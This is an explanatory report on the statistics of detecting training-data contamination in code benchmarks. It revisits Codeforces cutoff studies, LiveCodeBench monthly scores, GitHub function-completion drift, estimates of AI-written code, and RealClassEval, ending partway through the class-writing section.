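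Repeated attempts at each problem help more in paired comparisons, where much of the noise from the choice of problems cancels out. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging over many attempts reduces the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8 in an unpaired comparison, and from 8 points to between 2 and 4 in a paired one. A split by date is unpaired because the two groups contain different problems, so the smaller reduction applies.

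When a model attempts each problem several times, the correct method is to average the attempts at each problem, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Ten attempts at each of 392 problems produce 3,920 results per half. Counting each result as a separate observation would give a smallest detectable gap of 3.2 points, about half the true value.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next piece of text, doesn't solve this either. Gong and colleagues did this in their comparison by date. It removes most of the prediction noise, but each problem still ends in a pass or a fail, so the total variance is still p(1 − p). Miller shows that a temperature of zero can turn prediction noise into data noise. On a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of answering correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In his example this triples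 the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further attempts can no longer reduce the noise.

### Tests and problems that are not independent

Scoring the share of tests passed, as Roberts and colleagues do, produces far more results than there are problems, but results for the same problem are not independent. A program based on a misreading of the problem will probably fail most of its tests, and a correct program will pass them all, so tests after the first few add little information.

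Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

If each half of a study has 100 problems with 20 tests each, and ρ is 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.7, or 14.3. The 2,000 test results in each half are then equivalent to about 140 independent ones. With 500 tests per problem, as on some Codeforces problems, the 50,000 results would be equivalent to only about 143. At a 50% pass rate, the smallest gap the study can detect with 20 tests per problem is about 17 points, but treating the 2,000 results as independent would put it at 4.4. With an all-or-nothing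 score for each problem, it would be about 20. The estimate for DSEffi-Bench uses the same formula. Its sixteen models, with a correlation of 0.5, have a design effect of 8.5 and are equivalent to about two independent models.

Whole problems can also be related, for instance when they come from the same repository or contest. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated this correlation on two benchmarks. ρ was about 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from the same template, but only 0.037 for tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. With ρ at 0.037, 300 bugs drawn equally from three repositories have a design effect of about 4.7, so they provide only as much information as about 64 independent bugs.

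This calculation is too pessimistic for some splits by date. If both halves come from the same three repositories, a repository that is always hard lowers both pass rates, so its effect largely cancels out of the gap, leaving the change within each repository over time. The calculation applies in full when the older and newer code comes from different repositories. In either case, a result from three repositories is weak evidence about other repositories.

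Ignoring groups of related problems can make a study look much more precise than it is. Miller found that accounting for groups made standard errors up to three times as large. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The usual remedy is to estimate the standard error by resampling whole groups instead of single problems, but this requires enough groups. In Qiu's tests, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one repository. Qiu's alternative is to estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widen the interval accordingly. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of three other systems were enough for a good estimate.

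### Scores near 0% or 100%

Detecting a gap of a given size takes fewer problems when they are very easy or very hard, because p(1 − p) is small at both extremes. However, the largest gap that exposure can produce also shrinks as a model's solve rate approaches 100%. A model that already solves 98% of problems without having seen them can gain at most 2 points from exposure.

Suppose exposure lets a model solve a fifth of the problems it would otherwise fail, and the model has seen all of the older half and none of the newer. A model with a pass rate of 50% on new problems then scores 60% on old ones, and about 380 problems per half are enough to detect the gap. With a pass rate of 90% on new problems, the gap is only 2 points and detecting it takes about 3,200 problems per half. At 98%, the gap is 0.4 points and detecting it takes about 17,300. A stronger model can therefore show a much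 smaller gap than a weaker one even if exposure helps both with the same share of their failures.

When a model solves close to 0% of post-cutoff problems, the size of the gap depends on what it saw in training. If it can reproduce a memorised solution, the gap can be very large, as it was for GPT-4 on Codeforces. But if it saw only part of the material, such as the problem's text, it may still score close to zero on problems from both before and after the cutoff, and we would learn little about what was in the training data. Wang makes a related point that one success on a very hard test can be highly informative, but the usual result is an expected failure.

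The standard interval also becomes unreliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model solves every problem in a small sample, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the method overstates precision more generally. With samples of 100, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single pass rate, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width at these extremes. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100% for GPT-4's ten successes out of ten on older Codeforces problems, and from 0% to 28% for its ten failures out of ten on recent ones.

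## Contest problems published before and after the cutoff

Programming contests have produced thousands of problems with known dates, enough to detect effects much subtler than GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on Horace He's twenty problems. The main analysis by Roberts and colleagues covers 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and 1,378 from after it. Both models are now obsolete, but the study is still a useful example because the researchers looked for a pattern that a change in problem difficulty would not easily produce.

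### The raw gap on Codeforces

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues report overall pass rates in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, the 2024 conference version of their study. Each model wrote one program per problem, and the pass rate is the share of tests passed. GPT-4 scored 37% on the older problems and 16% on the newer ones, a gap of 21 points. GPT-3.5 scored 27% and 13%, a gap of 14. With this many problems, the standard error of each gap is only about a point, so chance is very unlikely to explain either one. Two other models, text-davinci-002 and Code Llama 34B, passed less than 1% of tests in both halves, so neither could show a sizable gap.

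A change in problem difficulty over time is a more serious explanation. Roberts and colleagues sorted the problems into four difficulty bands and compared the older and newer halves with a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two distributions differ. The test gave a statistic of 0.073 and a p-value of 0.995, which they took as evidence that difficulty had not changed.

However, they ran the test on the share of problems in each difficulty band instead of the number. A chi-squared statistic grows with the number of observations, and using shares that add up to 1 is equivalent to having only one observation. Multiplying their statistic of 0.073 by the 1,378 newer problems gives about 100, well above the significance threshold of 7.8. If their shares did add up to 1, the corrected test shows a clear change in the mix of difficulty, but not its direction.

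### Odds ratios and copies on GitHub

The main analysis is a regression that relates a model's success on a problem to the problem's Codeforces difficulty rating and to its "GitHub presence", the count of GitHub mentions described earlier. The regression works with odds. If a model passes a share p of tests, its odds of passing are p/(1 − p), so a pass rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a pass rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The equation is

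ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(difficulty) + β₂ × ln(GitHub presence),

with separate coefficients for the older and newer halves. Raising e to the power β₂ gives the odds ratio for GitHub presence, which is the factor by which the odds change when ln(GitHub presence) rises by one, with difficulty held constant. A rise of one means about 2.7 times as many mentions. A ratio of 1 means that mentions make no difference.

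For GPT-4, the ratio was 1.045 before the cutoff (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) and 1.000 after it (0.986 to 1.014). Widely copied problems were therefore easier for GPT-4 than other problems of the same rating, but only if they were published before the cutoff.

An odds ratio of 1.045 means that the odds of passing rise by 4.5%, so the pass rate rises by less than 4.5 percentage points. A pass rate of 37% is equivalent to odds of 0.587. Multiplying by 1.045 gives 0.614, or a pass rate of 38%. Ten times as many mentions would raise the pass rate to about 39%, and a thousand times as many to about 44%.

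The link is therefore much too weak to explain the whole gap. A fall in the pass rate from 37% to 16% means that the odds fall by a factor of about 3.1. At an odds ratio of 1.045 per unit, that would take a hundred-billion-fold drop in mentions. Exposure could still account for more of the gap than this suggests, because a few copies may help a model almost as much as a thousand, and the count of mentions is a crude measure of what was in the training data. A search for the problem title "Garland", for example, may find unrelated text. Random errors of this kind usually push an odds ratio towards 1.

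The table shows where the gap is. It gives GPT-4's predicted pass rates for problems mentioned once on GitHub, calculated from the equation's published coefficients.

| Codeforces rating | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,150 | 49% | 33% | 16 points |
| About 1,700 | 27% | 21% | 6 points |
| About 2,600 | 12% | 12% | None |

Difficulty affects GPT-4's performance more on the older problems than on the newer ones. If GPT-4 were simply reproducing memorised solutions, difficulty should matter less for the older problems, because the model wouldn't have to work out the solutions. The result doesn't rule out memorisation, since easy problems have shorter solutions and more people solve them, so the model probably sees more copies and has less to memorise in each. But it could also mean that newer problems with low ratings have become harder for models in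 some way that the ratings don't capture.

### Why the link is stronger evidence than the gap

If Codeforces made its problems harder in late 2021, GPT-4 would score lower on problems published after its cutoff even if it had memorised nothing. But that change would not explain better performance on older problems that had been widely copied than on other older problems.

If people tend to copy problems that are clearer or more conventional than others with the same rating, GPT-4 would do better on widely copied problems even without having seen them. But this should be true of problems from both before and after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues found a link between copies and GPT-4's success before the cutoff and none after it, which is what we would expect if exposure to the copies in training caused the link. Any other explanation has to account for both the link and its disappearance.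 The newer problems serve as a control group, because they show how strongly copies and success are related when the copies appeared too late to be in the training data.

One rival explanation, the age of the problems, fits both facts. The older half covers more than eleven years, and a problem from 2012 has had far longer to be copied than one from 2021. If early Codeforces problems are also easier for a model than later ones with the same rating, copies and success will be correlated in the older half even without any exposure. The newer half covers less than two years, so the same trend would produce almost no correlation there.

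The regression has no term for publication date, and adding one would be the natural way to test this. A researcher could also compare only problems published in the same year. If exposure caused the link, it should still appear within each year before the cutoff.

The shorter period also changes what the count of mentions measures. A problem from May 2023 had only two months to collect mentions before Roberts and colleagues counted them, so among such recent problems the count may depend more on age than on popularity. GPT-4's interval for the newer half, 0.986 to 1.014, is narrow enough to exclude 1.045, so too little data doesn't explain why it shows no link there. But a tenfold difference in mentions may mean something different for problems that are a few months old.

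### A significant result and a non-significant one

For GPT-3.5, the GitHub ratio was 1.025 before the cutoff, which is significant, and 1.014 after it, which is not (p = 0.081). This difference in significance doesn't show that the ratio changed at the cutoff, though it may resemble GPT-4's pattern, because two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The argument depends on such a change, so the change itself needs a test.

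This test subtracts the logarithm of one ratio from that of the other and combines their standard errors as for any two independent estimates. For GPT-3.5, the logarithms are 0.0247 and 0.0139, with standard errors of about 0.0030 and 0.0081. The difference is 0.0108, with a standard error of 0.0086 and a p-value of about 0.21. The table expresses this difference as one ratio divided by the other, with intervals calculated from the published ones. If exposure has an effect, the values in the last column should be above 1.

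| Model | GitHub ratio before the cutoff | GitHub ratio after the cutoff | Before divided by after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) | 1.045 (1.029–1.061) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) | 1.011 (0.994–1.028) |
| Code Bison | 1.033 (1.027–1.040) | 1.023 (0.978–1.071) | 1.010 (0.965–1.057) |

Only GPT-4 shows a clear change. The 2024 version added Code Bison, a Google model with an assumed cutoff of February 2023. Only 217 problems were published after that cutoff, so the model's interval is compatible with no change or with one as large as GPT-4's.

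In the 2023 version, Roberts and colleagues concluded that both GPT models had probably seen the problems. They also suggested that GPT-3.5's ratio stayed above 1 after the cutoff because it had trained on more of the newer problems than GPT-4 had. That is possible, but sampling error explains the figure just as well. In the 2024 version, they point out that GPT-4 is the only model whose two intervals do not overlap, and their main findings now include exposure only for GPT-4. The correction is sensible, although checking for overlap is stricter than necessary, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

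### Intervals that are too narrow

All these intervals treat a problem's tests as independent trials, which they are not, as the previous section explained. The published log-likelihoods show how badly this assumption fits. A regression's log-likelihood measures how well its predictions match the data, and values closer to zero mean a better match. If tests were independent and the regression were correct, a problem with 20 tests would contribute about −2 on average, and one with 500 tests about −4. For the older half of GPT-4's problems, the log-likelihood totals −61,829 over 6,738 problems, or −9.2 per problem.

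A common rough correction multiplies each standard error by the square root of the deviance per problem. The deviance is at most twice the size of the log-likelihood, so the factor here is at most 4.3 before the cutoff and 2.2 after it. With these factors, GPT-4's ratio before the cutoff has an interval of about 1.02 to 1.07. The p-value for the change at the cutoff rises from one in a hundred million to about 0.03, which is barely significant. GPT-3.5's ratio before the cutoff becomes borderline.

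Another analysis in the study, which uses only public tests, gives a similar result. Codeforces shows contestants a few public tests in the problem statement and keeps the others private until after the contest. On the public tests, Roberts and colleagues found GPT-4 ratios of 1.044 before the cutoff and 0.998 after it. Each problem has far fewer public tests than private ones, so treating them as independent causes less error. The p-value for the change is about 0.02. GPT-4's result is therefore still supported, but with much less certainty than the published intervals imply.

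Separating the tests also matters because the researchers had private tests for 92% of the older problems but only 59% of the newer ones. Many newer problems were therefore scored only on the examples in the problem statement, which makes the raw gap harder to interpret. This has little effect on the GitHub result, because the private tests alone give almost the same ratios, 1.045 and 0.997.

### Titles and Project Euler

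If mentions on GitHub measure exposure, a model should be better at recalling the titles of widely copied problems. Roberts and colleagues gave problem numbers and asked for the titles, but found no link between correct recall and GitHub presence, before or after the cutoff. This is surprising because their GitHub search looked for titles, among other things.

The title-recall test may be a poor test of memory, which should show a large fall at the cutoff. For a problem of medium difficulty, the published coefficients imply that GPT-4 recalled about 27% of title words before the cutoff and 25% after it. For GPT-3.5, the figures are about 6% and 7%. Either the models guessed many of these words because they are common, or they had seen the newer titles too.

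Project Euler provided 765 older problems and 72 newer ones. Its problems usually have a single number as the answer, and the researchers asked for that number instead of code. A correct answer may therefore be better evidence of memorisation than a working program, since finding many of these answers takes a long computer search. GPT-4's GitHub ratio for the older problems was 1.478, with an interval of about 1.13 to 1.95, a much stronger link than on Codeforces. GPT-3.5's ratio was 1.277 and not significant.

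Neither model solved any of the 72 newer problems, so a regression cannot estimate whether success is more common among the widely copied ones. The published table gives a GitHub ratio of 1.000 for this half, but the interval is unlimited, so the ratio is not evidence that there is no link. Project Euler therefore has no usable placebo group. Among the older problems, widely copied ones were solved more often, which could be because people post answers to the problems that are easiest to solve. The 72 failures show only that the true pass rate on newer problems was probably below about 5%.

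### LiveCodeBench's monthly windows

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected problems from contests held since May 2023, recorded the date of each contest, and plotted models' scores by month. Unlike a single before-and-after comparison, a monthly plot can show whether a score falls suddenly at the cutoff or declines gradually. The preprint covers 511 problems: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Each model made ten attempts per problem, and an attempt counted only if it passed every test.

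Scores fell most for the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2023. Its 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. The version trained further to follow instructions also scored much lower on problems published after August. Since the base model's score fell too, the earlier problems were probably in the text and code used for the first stage of training. DeepSeek's developers had noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August, and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

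GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, which Jain and colleagues give as the model's cutoff. These falls are more convincing than a fall at an arbitrary date because each happened when it would be expected from a release date or a stated cutoff.

Each window contains few problems. The 235 LeetCode problems amount to about 18 a month, and at a pass rate of 50% the smallest detectable gap between two months is about 47 percentage points. The conference version, *LiveCodeBench* by Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), extends the collection to 612 problems and uses two-month windows of about 40 LeetCode problems, which reduces the smallest detectable gap to about 31 points. DeepSeek's fall from 60% to almost zero is clear even with 18 problems a month. For GPT-4o, the timing of the fall and its persistence over several windows are stronger evidence than the difference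 between any two windows.

Codestral, a code model from the French company Mistral, had a smaller gap that may be due to chance. It solved 36.5% of problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. If these figures include problems from all three sites, there were roughly 355 older problems and 155 newer ones, and the 8.2-point gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which puts it just short of statistical significance. If they include only LeetCode problems, the standard error is larger.

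Claude 3's results are unclear. The conference version mentions a sharp fall, which it dates to April 2023 in one place and April 2024 in another, but it also says that Claude 3's scores did not vary significantly by month.

### Why the falls were on LeetCode

Jain and colleagues found that scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems. Scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable, with the possible exception of May and June 2023. This difference is evidence against a general explanation, such as models doing worse on anything recent, which should lower scores on both sites. The difference is consistent with models having seen solutions in training if LeetCode solutions are more common in the training data than AtCoder solutions. That is plausible because many programmers use LeetCode to prepare for job interviews.

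However, LeetCode's problems or tests could also have changed. Unlike AtCoder, LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had to generate tests for its problems. For some of the more recent LeetCode problems, they also added tests that incorrect submissions had failed on the site. Such tests are good at catching mistakes, so the newer problems may have been marked more strictly. Results on AtCoder cannot show whether this happened, but another model's results on the same LeetCode problems can.

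### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Suppose model A has a training cutoff of August 2023 and model B has a cutoff of April 2023. Both attempt the same two sets of problems, one published from May to August 2023 and the other from September to December. A could have been trained on the earlier set but not the later one, and B could not have been trained on either. Suppose also that the later problems are harder, which lowers each model's score by 12 points, and that exposure adds 10 points to A's score on the earlier set.

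| | May to August | September to December | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A without exposure (unobservable) | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Model A as measured | 50% | 28% | 22 points |
| Model B as measured | 55% | 43% | 12 points |

A has a gap of 22 points between the two periods, and B has a gap of 12 points on the same problems without having seen either set. Subtracting B's gap from A's leaves 10 points, the true effect of exposure, whereas a researcher looking only at A might attribute all 22 points to contamination. Economists call this subtraction difference-in-differences. In the notation used earlier, both gaps contain the same d, so it cancels. B is the better model, but this doesn't affect the result because the calculation uses only each model's change between the two periods.

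The version of GPT-4 Turbo that Jain and colleagues tested on LiveCodeBench has an April 2023 cutoff, so every problem in the collection was new to it. Its scores show no drastic change from month to month, and neither do those of Gemini Pro or Mistral Large. If LeetCode's problems or their tests had suddenly become much harder in September 2023, these models' scores should have fallen too. Exposure to the earlier problems in training is therefore by far the best explanation for the sharp drop in DeepSeek's scores. Claude 3, with an August 2023 cutoff, could have been trained on the same problems as the DeepSeek models, yet the preprint reports no comparable drop. Publication before the cutoff is evidently not enough for a problem to give a model a large benefit.

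This method fails if harder problems affect the two models differently. Suppose the later problems halve both models' odds of success. A model that solved 50% of the earlier problems would solve 33% of the later ones, a drop of 17 points. A model that solved 20% would fall to 11%, a drop of 9 points. Subtracting one drop from the other leaves an apparent exposure effect of 8 points, even if neither model has seen any of the problems. Comparing odds instead of percentages fixes this example, but only because the later problems halved the odds for both models. A new type of problem that only one model handles well would still distort the result. Choosing two models with similar scores on problems that neither has seen reduces the risk.

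The comparison also fails if model B, the comparison model, has seen some of the earlier problems, because of a wrong cutoff date or later training. If exposure had added 6 points to B's score on the earlier set, B's gap would be 18 points instead of 12, and the estimated effect on A would be 4 points instead of 10. The estimate measures how much more exposure helped A than B, so a result near zero may mean that both benefited about equally.

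Sampling error also remains. The difference between two models' gaps is about as noisy as either gap alone, as explained in the previous section. With 40 problems per window, the method can remove a shared change in difficulty but cannot detect an exposure effect much smaller than 31 points.

The Codeforces data would allow a more precise comparison, because about 1,160 of the problems came out between GPT-4's cutoff in September 2021 and Code Bison's assumed cutoff in February 2023. If exposure causes the link between GitHub copies and performance, Code Bison but not GPT-4 should do better on the widely copied problems in this group than on the others. The problems and their mention counts would be the same for both models, so differences in age between the older and newer halves could not explain the result.

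Jain and colleagues also compare scores on the easy LiveCodeBench problems with scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Base models and commercial models score about the same on both, but many fine-tuned open models score much higher on HumanEval+. For example, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scores 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. HumanEval+ is not generally that much easier for the other models, so something in the fine-tuned models' training raised their scores on it. But the two benchmarks differ in style as well as age, so practice on many short Python exercises could have the same effect as exposure to HumanEval itself.

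### Contest benchmarks in late 2026

LiveCodeBench was designed to test each model on problems newer than its training cutoff, but it can no longer do this for current models. As of 10 July 2026, the latest official release was still version 6, with 1,055 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru. The contest dates in a copy on Hugging Face run from 7 May 2023 to 6 April 2025. The last contest was 14 months before the latest Claude models' June 2026 cutoff, so the benchmark has no problems from after that cutoff.

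Scores on *LiveCodeBench* are also close to the maximum, so Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. As of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 is first on the Vals AI leaderboard at 90.52%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 89.78%. These are overall scores on problems that the models could have seen in training, so they do not show how much of the improvement since 2024 comes from better programming and how much from exposure to the problems.

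Version 6 is still useful for studying older models. The first release had 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024, according to NVIDIA's *livecodebench* documentation, and the number of problems published after the cutoff of a model like GPT-4o has grown a great deal since then. Tools such as EvalScope's *live code bench* let researchers select problems by start and end date. Version 6 has roughly 240 problems from before GPT-4o's November 2023 cutoff and 815 from after it. The smallest detectable performance gap between the two groups is about 10 points, and adding problems from before May 2023 could lower it.

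Newer contest benchmarks still have limits for comparing performance before and after a training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses harder problems from Codeforces and international olympiads, and is designed for daily updates. But the 584 problems in the paper all date from before 25 April 2025, so a current model needs problems from later updates. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends LiveCodeBench from Python to other programming languages. This could help separate memorised code from general problem-solving, since a solution may be common online in one language and rare in another, but the translated problems are no newer than the originals. *InteractBench* includes more recent models, but its cumulative averages could hide a sudden fall in performance.

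A new collection of problems could fill this gap. LiveCodeBench gathered about 46 problems a month, and at that rate about 230 problems from after June 2026 would be available by early December. Together with the 1,055 existing problems, they would be enough to detect a difference of about 6 points for a model that solves 90%. Researchers would need to use the same sites, difficulty limits and methods of generating tests for both sets.

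## Functions and classes from GitHub before and after the cutoff

Contest problems are unusual because thousands of people publish solutions to the same task. Most code on GitHub is copied far less, so it probably appears only a few times in a model's training data, if at all. Two studies compared models on older and newer GitHub code, one using short functions and the other using whole classes (bundles of related functions and data). In both, models often did as well or better on the newer code, so most of the gaps (older minus newer) are negative.

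### Completing the last line of a function

Cao and colleagues removed the last statement from Python functions and asked eight models to supply it. They sampled 384 functions from each year from 2018 to 2023, and more from after October 2023, which was later than every model's cutoff. An answer usually had to match the original statement exactly. Exact matching requires no tests, but it marks working alternatives as wrong. It should also favour a model that has memorised a function, because the model will reproduce the exact wording.

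The table shows the pass@1 scores. The gap is the score on code from 2021 minus the score on code from after October 2023. Its interval is based on the assumption that the later sample also had 384 functions, which is consistent with all eight published scores.

| Model | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | After October 2023 | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 29.4% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 33.9% | −4.5 (−11.1 to 2.1) |
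| StarChat | 38.5% | 32.6% | 39.3% | 41.9% | −3.4 (−10.3 to 3.5) |
| WizardCoder | 40.4% | 34.1% | 40.6% | 43.8% | −3.4 (−10.4 to 3.6) |
| CodeLlama | 38.5% | 33.6% | 38.0% | 43.2% | −4.7 (−11.6 to 2.2) |
| Phind | 44.3% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 46.4% | −2.1 (−9.1 to 4.9) |
| ChatGLM2 | 21.4% | 22.1% | 22.7% | 27.3% | −5.9 (−12.0 to 0.2) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 31.8% | 28.1% | 34.1% | 37.5% | −5.7 (−12.4 to 1.0) |
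| GitHub Copilot | 53.4% | 44.8% | 50.5% | 56.0% | −2.6 (−9.6 to 4.4) |

All eight models scored 2.1 to 5.9 points higher on the newest code than on code from 2021. But the margin of error for one model is about ±7 points, as calculated earlier, so none of these differences is significant on its own.

The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it would be from eight independent models, which would all move in the same direction by chance less than 1% of the time. These models were tested on the same functions, and several are closely related: StarChat and WizardCoder are fine-tuned versions of StarCoder, and Phind is a fine-tuned CodeLlama. With Wang's correlation of 0.5 between models, the average gap of −4.0 points has a margin of error of about ±5 points.

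Using more of the older data gives a clearer result. The four samples from 2018 to 2021 contain 1,536 functions, almost all from before the models' cutoffs. The newest code has an advantage of 5.1 points over their average, with a margin of about ±4. This is statistically significant, even if the correlation between models is 0.7.

Cao and colleagues also claim that every model did better on 2023 code than on code from any earlier year, but in their own table this is true of only four of the eight models at pass@1 (StarCoder, StarChat, WizardCoder and ChatGPT-3.5) and only three at pass@5. At pass@1, CodeLlama and Copilot did better on code from 2021 than on 2023 code, ChatGLM2 did better on code from 2019 and 2020, and Phind did better on code from each year from 2018 to 2021. All eight models did, however, have higher pass@1 scores on code from after October 2023 than on code from any year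 from 2018 to 2022.

StarCoder's result is the most informative about memorisation, because its developers disclosed its training data. It trained on The Stack, a public collection of GitHub code that runs to March 2022. Cao and colleagues took their pre-April 2022 functions from a later version of the same collection, so StarCoder had probably seen many of them. Yet it completed the last line of only about 30% of the functions from 2018 to 2021, compared with 34% of those from after October 2023. It can therefore have recalled at most 30% of the older last lines from this prompt. It probably recalled far fewer, since its score on unseen code shows that many last lines are easy to guess, often because a Python function ends by returning a value it has just computed.

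### Drift between 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT-3.5's training cutoff was September 2021, so its training data should not include any of the code from 2022 or later. Its score still rose from 28.1% on 2022 code to 37.5% on code from after October 2023. This 9.4-point rise is 2.8 standard errors, although comparing the lowest score with the highest exaggerates the change. Exposure cannot easily explain the rise, since both sets of code are from after the cutoff. If the rise is real, it comes from drift, and drift of this size could hide a substantial benefit from exposure.

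Cao and colleagues attribute the lower scores on 2022 code to its greater complexity. They measured complexity by counting the decision points in each function and by estimating how hard its structure is for a person to follow. But the 2023 functions were the most complex on both measures, and most models did better on them. Average length stayed at about 16 lines. The complexity of a whole function may also have little to do with how predictable its last line is.

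A change in the source of the code is another possible cause. The functions from before April 2022 come from The Stack v2, which includes a broad range of openly licensed projects. The later ones come from new repositories with more than 50 stars. The newest code therefore differs from the oldest in popularity as well as date, and popular projects may follow more conventional styles.

The choice of source can affect scores more than the date does. The eight models scored 7 to 17 points higher on functions from CoderEval, a benchmark released in January 2023, than on the 2021 functions. The 2022 results are some evidence against this explanation, because three-quarters of that year falls after the change of source and most models did worse on that year's functions. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 2022 functions came from each source, which the paper does not report.

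StarCoder's perplexity scores also suggest that the newer code is more predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely pieces of text. StarCoder's average perplexity was lowest, at 3.37, on functions from 2023, the only year of code that it could not have seen in training. A researcher who took low perplexity as a sign of exposure would have wrongly concluded that StarCoder had seen the 2023 code.

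### Code written with AI

Cao and colleagues suggest that models score higher on newer code because of programming assistants. AI-written code may be easier for models to complete.

They support this with GitHub's figure that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of code in languages such as Python. But the figure covers only files in which programmers had Copilot switched on (GitHub, 2022). The share of all new code was much lower.

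Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated that share directly in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025). They trained a classifier to distinguish human-written Python functions from AI-written ones and applied it to 31 million functions on GitHub. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. They made the AI examples by having one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. Both sets therefore covered the same tasks, which made it harder for the classifier to tell them apart by subject matter.

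Any such classifier makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. If it flags a share d of all functions, a share t of AI-written functions and a share f of human-written ones, the estimated share of AI-written code is

(d − f) / (t − f).

If a classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions, 10% of human-written ones and 34% of the functions in a sample, then AI wrote an estimated 30% of the sample. This calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates stay constant. If human programmers gradually adopted habits that the classifier associates with AI, the estimate would be too high for recent years. Daniotti and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding human-written benchmark functions from later years.

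An earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* estimates that AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions from US programmers in December 2024, and between 12% and 24% in the five other countries studied. The version published in *Science* (2026) puts the US figure at 29%. For 2022, Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* gives a US share of 5%. The US share in late 2023 was probably between the 2022 and 2024 figures.

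Suppose AI wrote 15% of the functions, and the human-written ones were as easy to complete as those from 2018 to 2021, on which the eight models averaged 36%. To raise the overall score by 5.1 points, the models would have to score 5.1/0.15, or 34 points, higher on the AI-written functions, completing about 70% of them. If AI wrote 40% of the functions, an advantage of 13 points would be enough. AI-written code could therefore explain the whole increase only if it was much easier to complete, but it may well explain part of it.

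An assistant should do especially well on code that it helped to write, but the samples are too small to test this by ranking Copilot's improvement on the newest code against that of the other models. Its improvement was the second smallest of the eight when measured against 2021 code, but the second largest when measured against the average for 2018 to 2021. GitHub also changed the model behind Copilot at the end of November 2023. A better test would be to run a classifier like Daniotti and colleagues' on the newer functions and compare pass rates on those it labels human-written and AI-written.

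### Rewriting the older functions

Cao and colleagues also rewrote the 2021 functions without changing what they do. If models relied on memorised text, changing that text should lower their scores. Replacing variable names with synonyms had little effect, from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 3.7. Swapping one kind of loop for another appeared to raise every model's score, by 1.7 to 11.4 points.

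The loop result is misleading because the rewriting applies only to functions that contain a suitable loop. The published scores are consistent with a group of about 122 functions, compared with 384 in the original group. The scores may therefore have risen only because functions with loops have more predictable endings. A fair comparison would use the same functions before and after rewriting.

Adding code to measure a function's speed or memory use lowered all eight scores, by 1.9 to 15.9 points. The extra code may have disrupted recall or made the prompt confusing. Applying the same change to the 2023 functions would help distinguish these explanations. A confusing prompt should lower scores on both groups by about the same amount, while disrupted recall should lower them more on the older functions.

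### Writing whole classes

Rahman and colleagues set a harder task with RealClassEval, a collection of 200 older and 200 newer Python classes from GitHub projects. They gave the models a skeleton of each class, containing the names and inputs of its methods (the functions that belong to it) and any documentation. The models had to write the missing code without seeing the rest of the project.

The older classes come from projects in the 2019 CodeSearchNet dataset, and the newer ones come from repositories created after 31 March 2025. The researchers filtered both groups for project size, activity, licensing and code quality, then sampled classes at random. They excluded classes that needed a complicated environment to run.

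Rahman and colleagues generated tests for the 400 classes automatically, using a program called Pynguin, because writing them by hand would have required knowledge of many different projects. Pynguin is designed to run as many branches of the code as possible, where a branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point. Its tests covered 58.7% of branches in the real classes, so they could miss errors in the rest. In a manual review of 78 sets of tests, 88.5% contained explicit checks on the results, but those checks may not capture what the original programmer intended.

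The pass rate here is the share of a class's tests that the generated code passes, averaged over classes. The seven models scored between 25% and 34% on the real classes and between 84% and 89% on ClassEval, a hand-made benchmark of 100 class-writing tasks.

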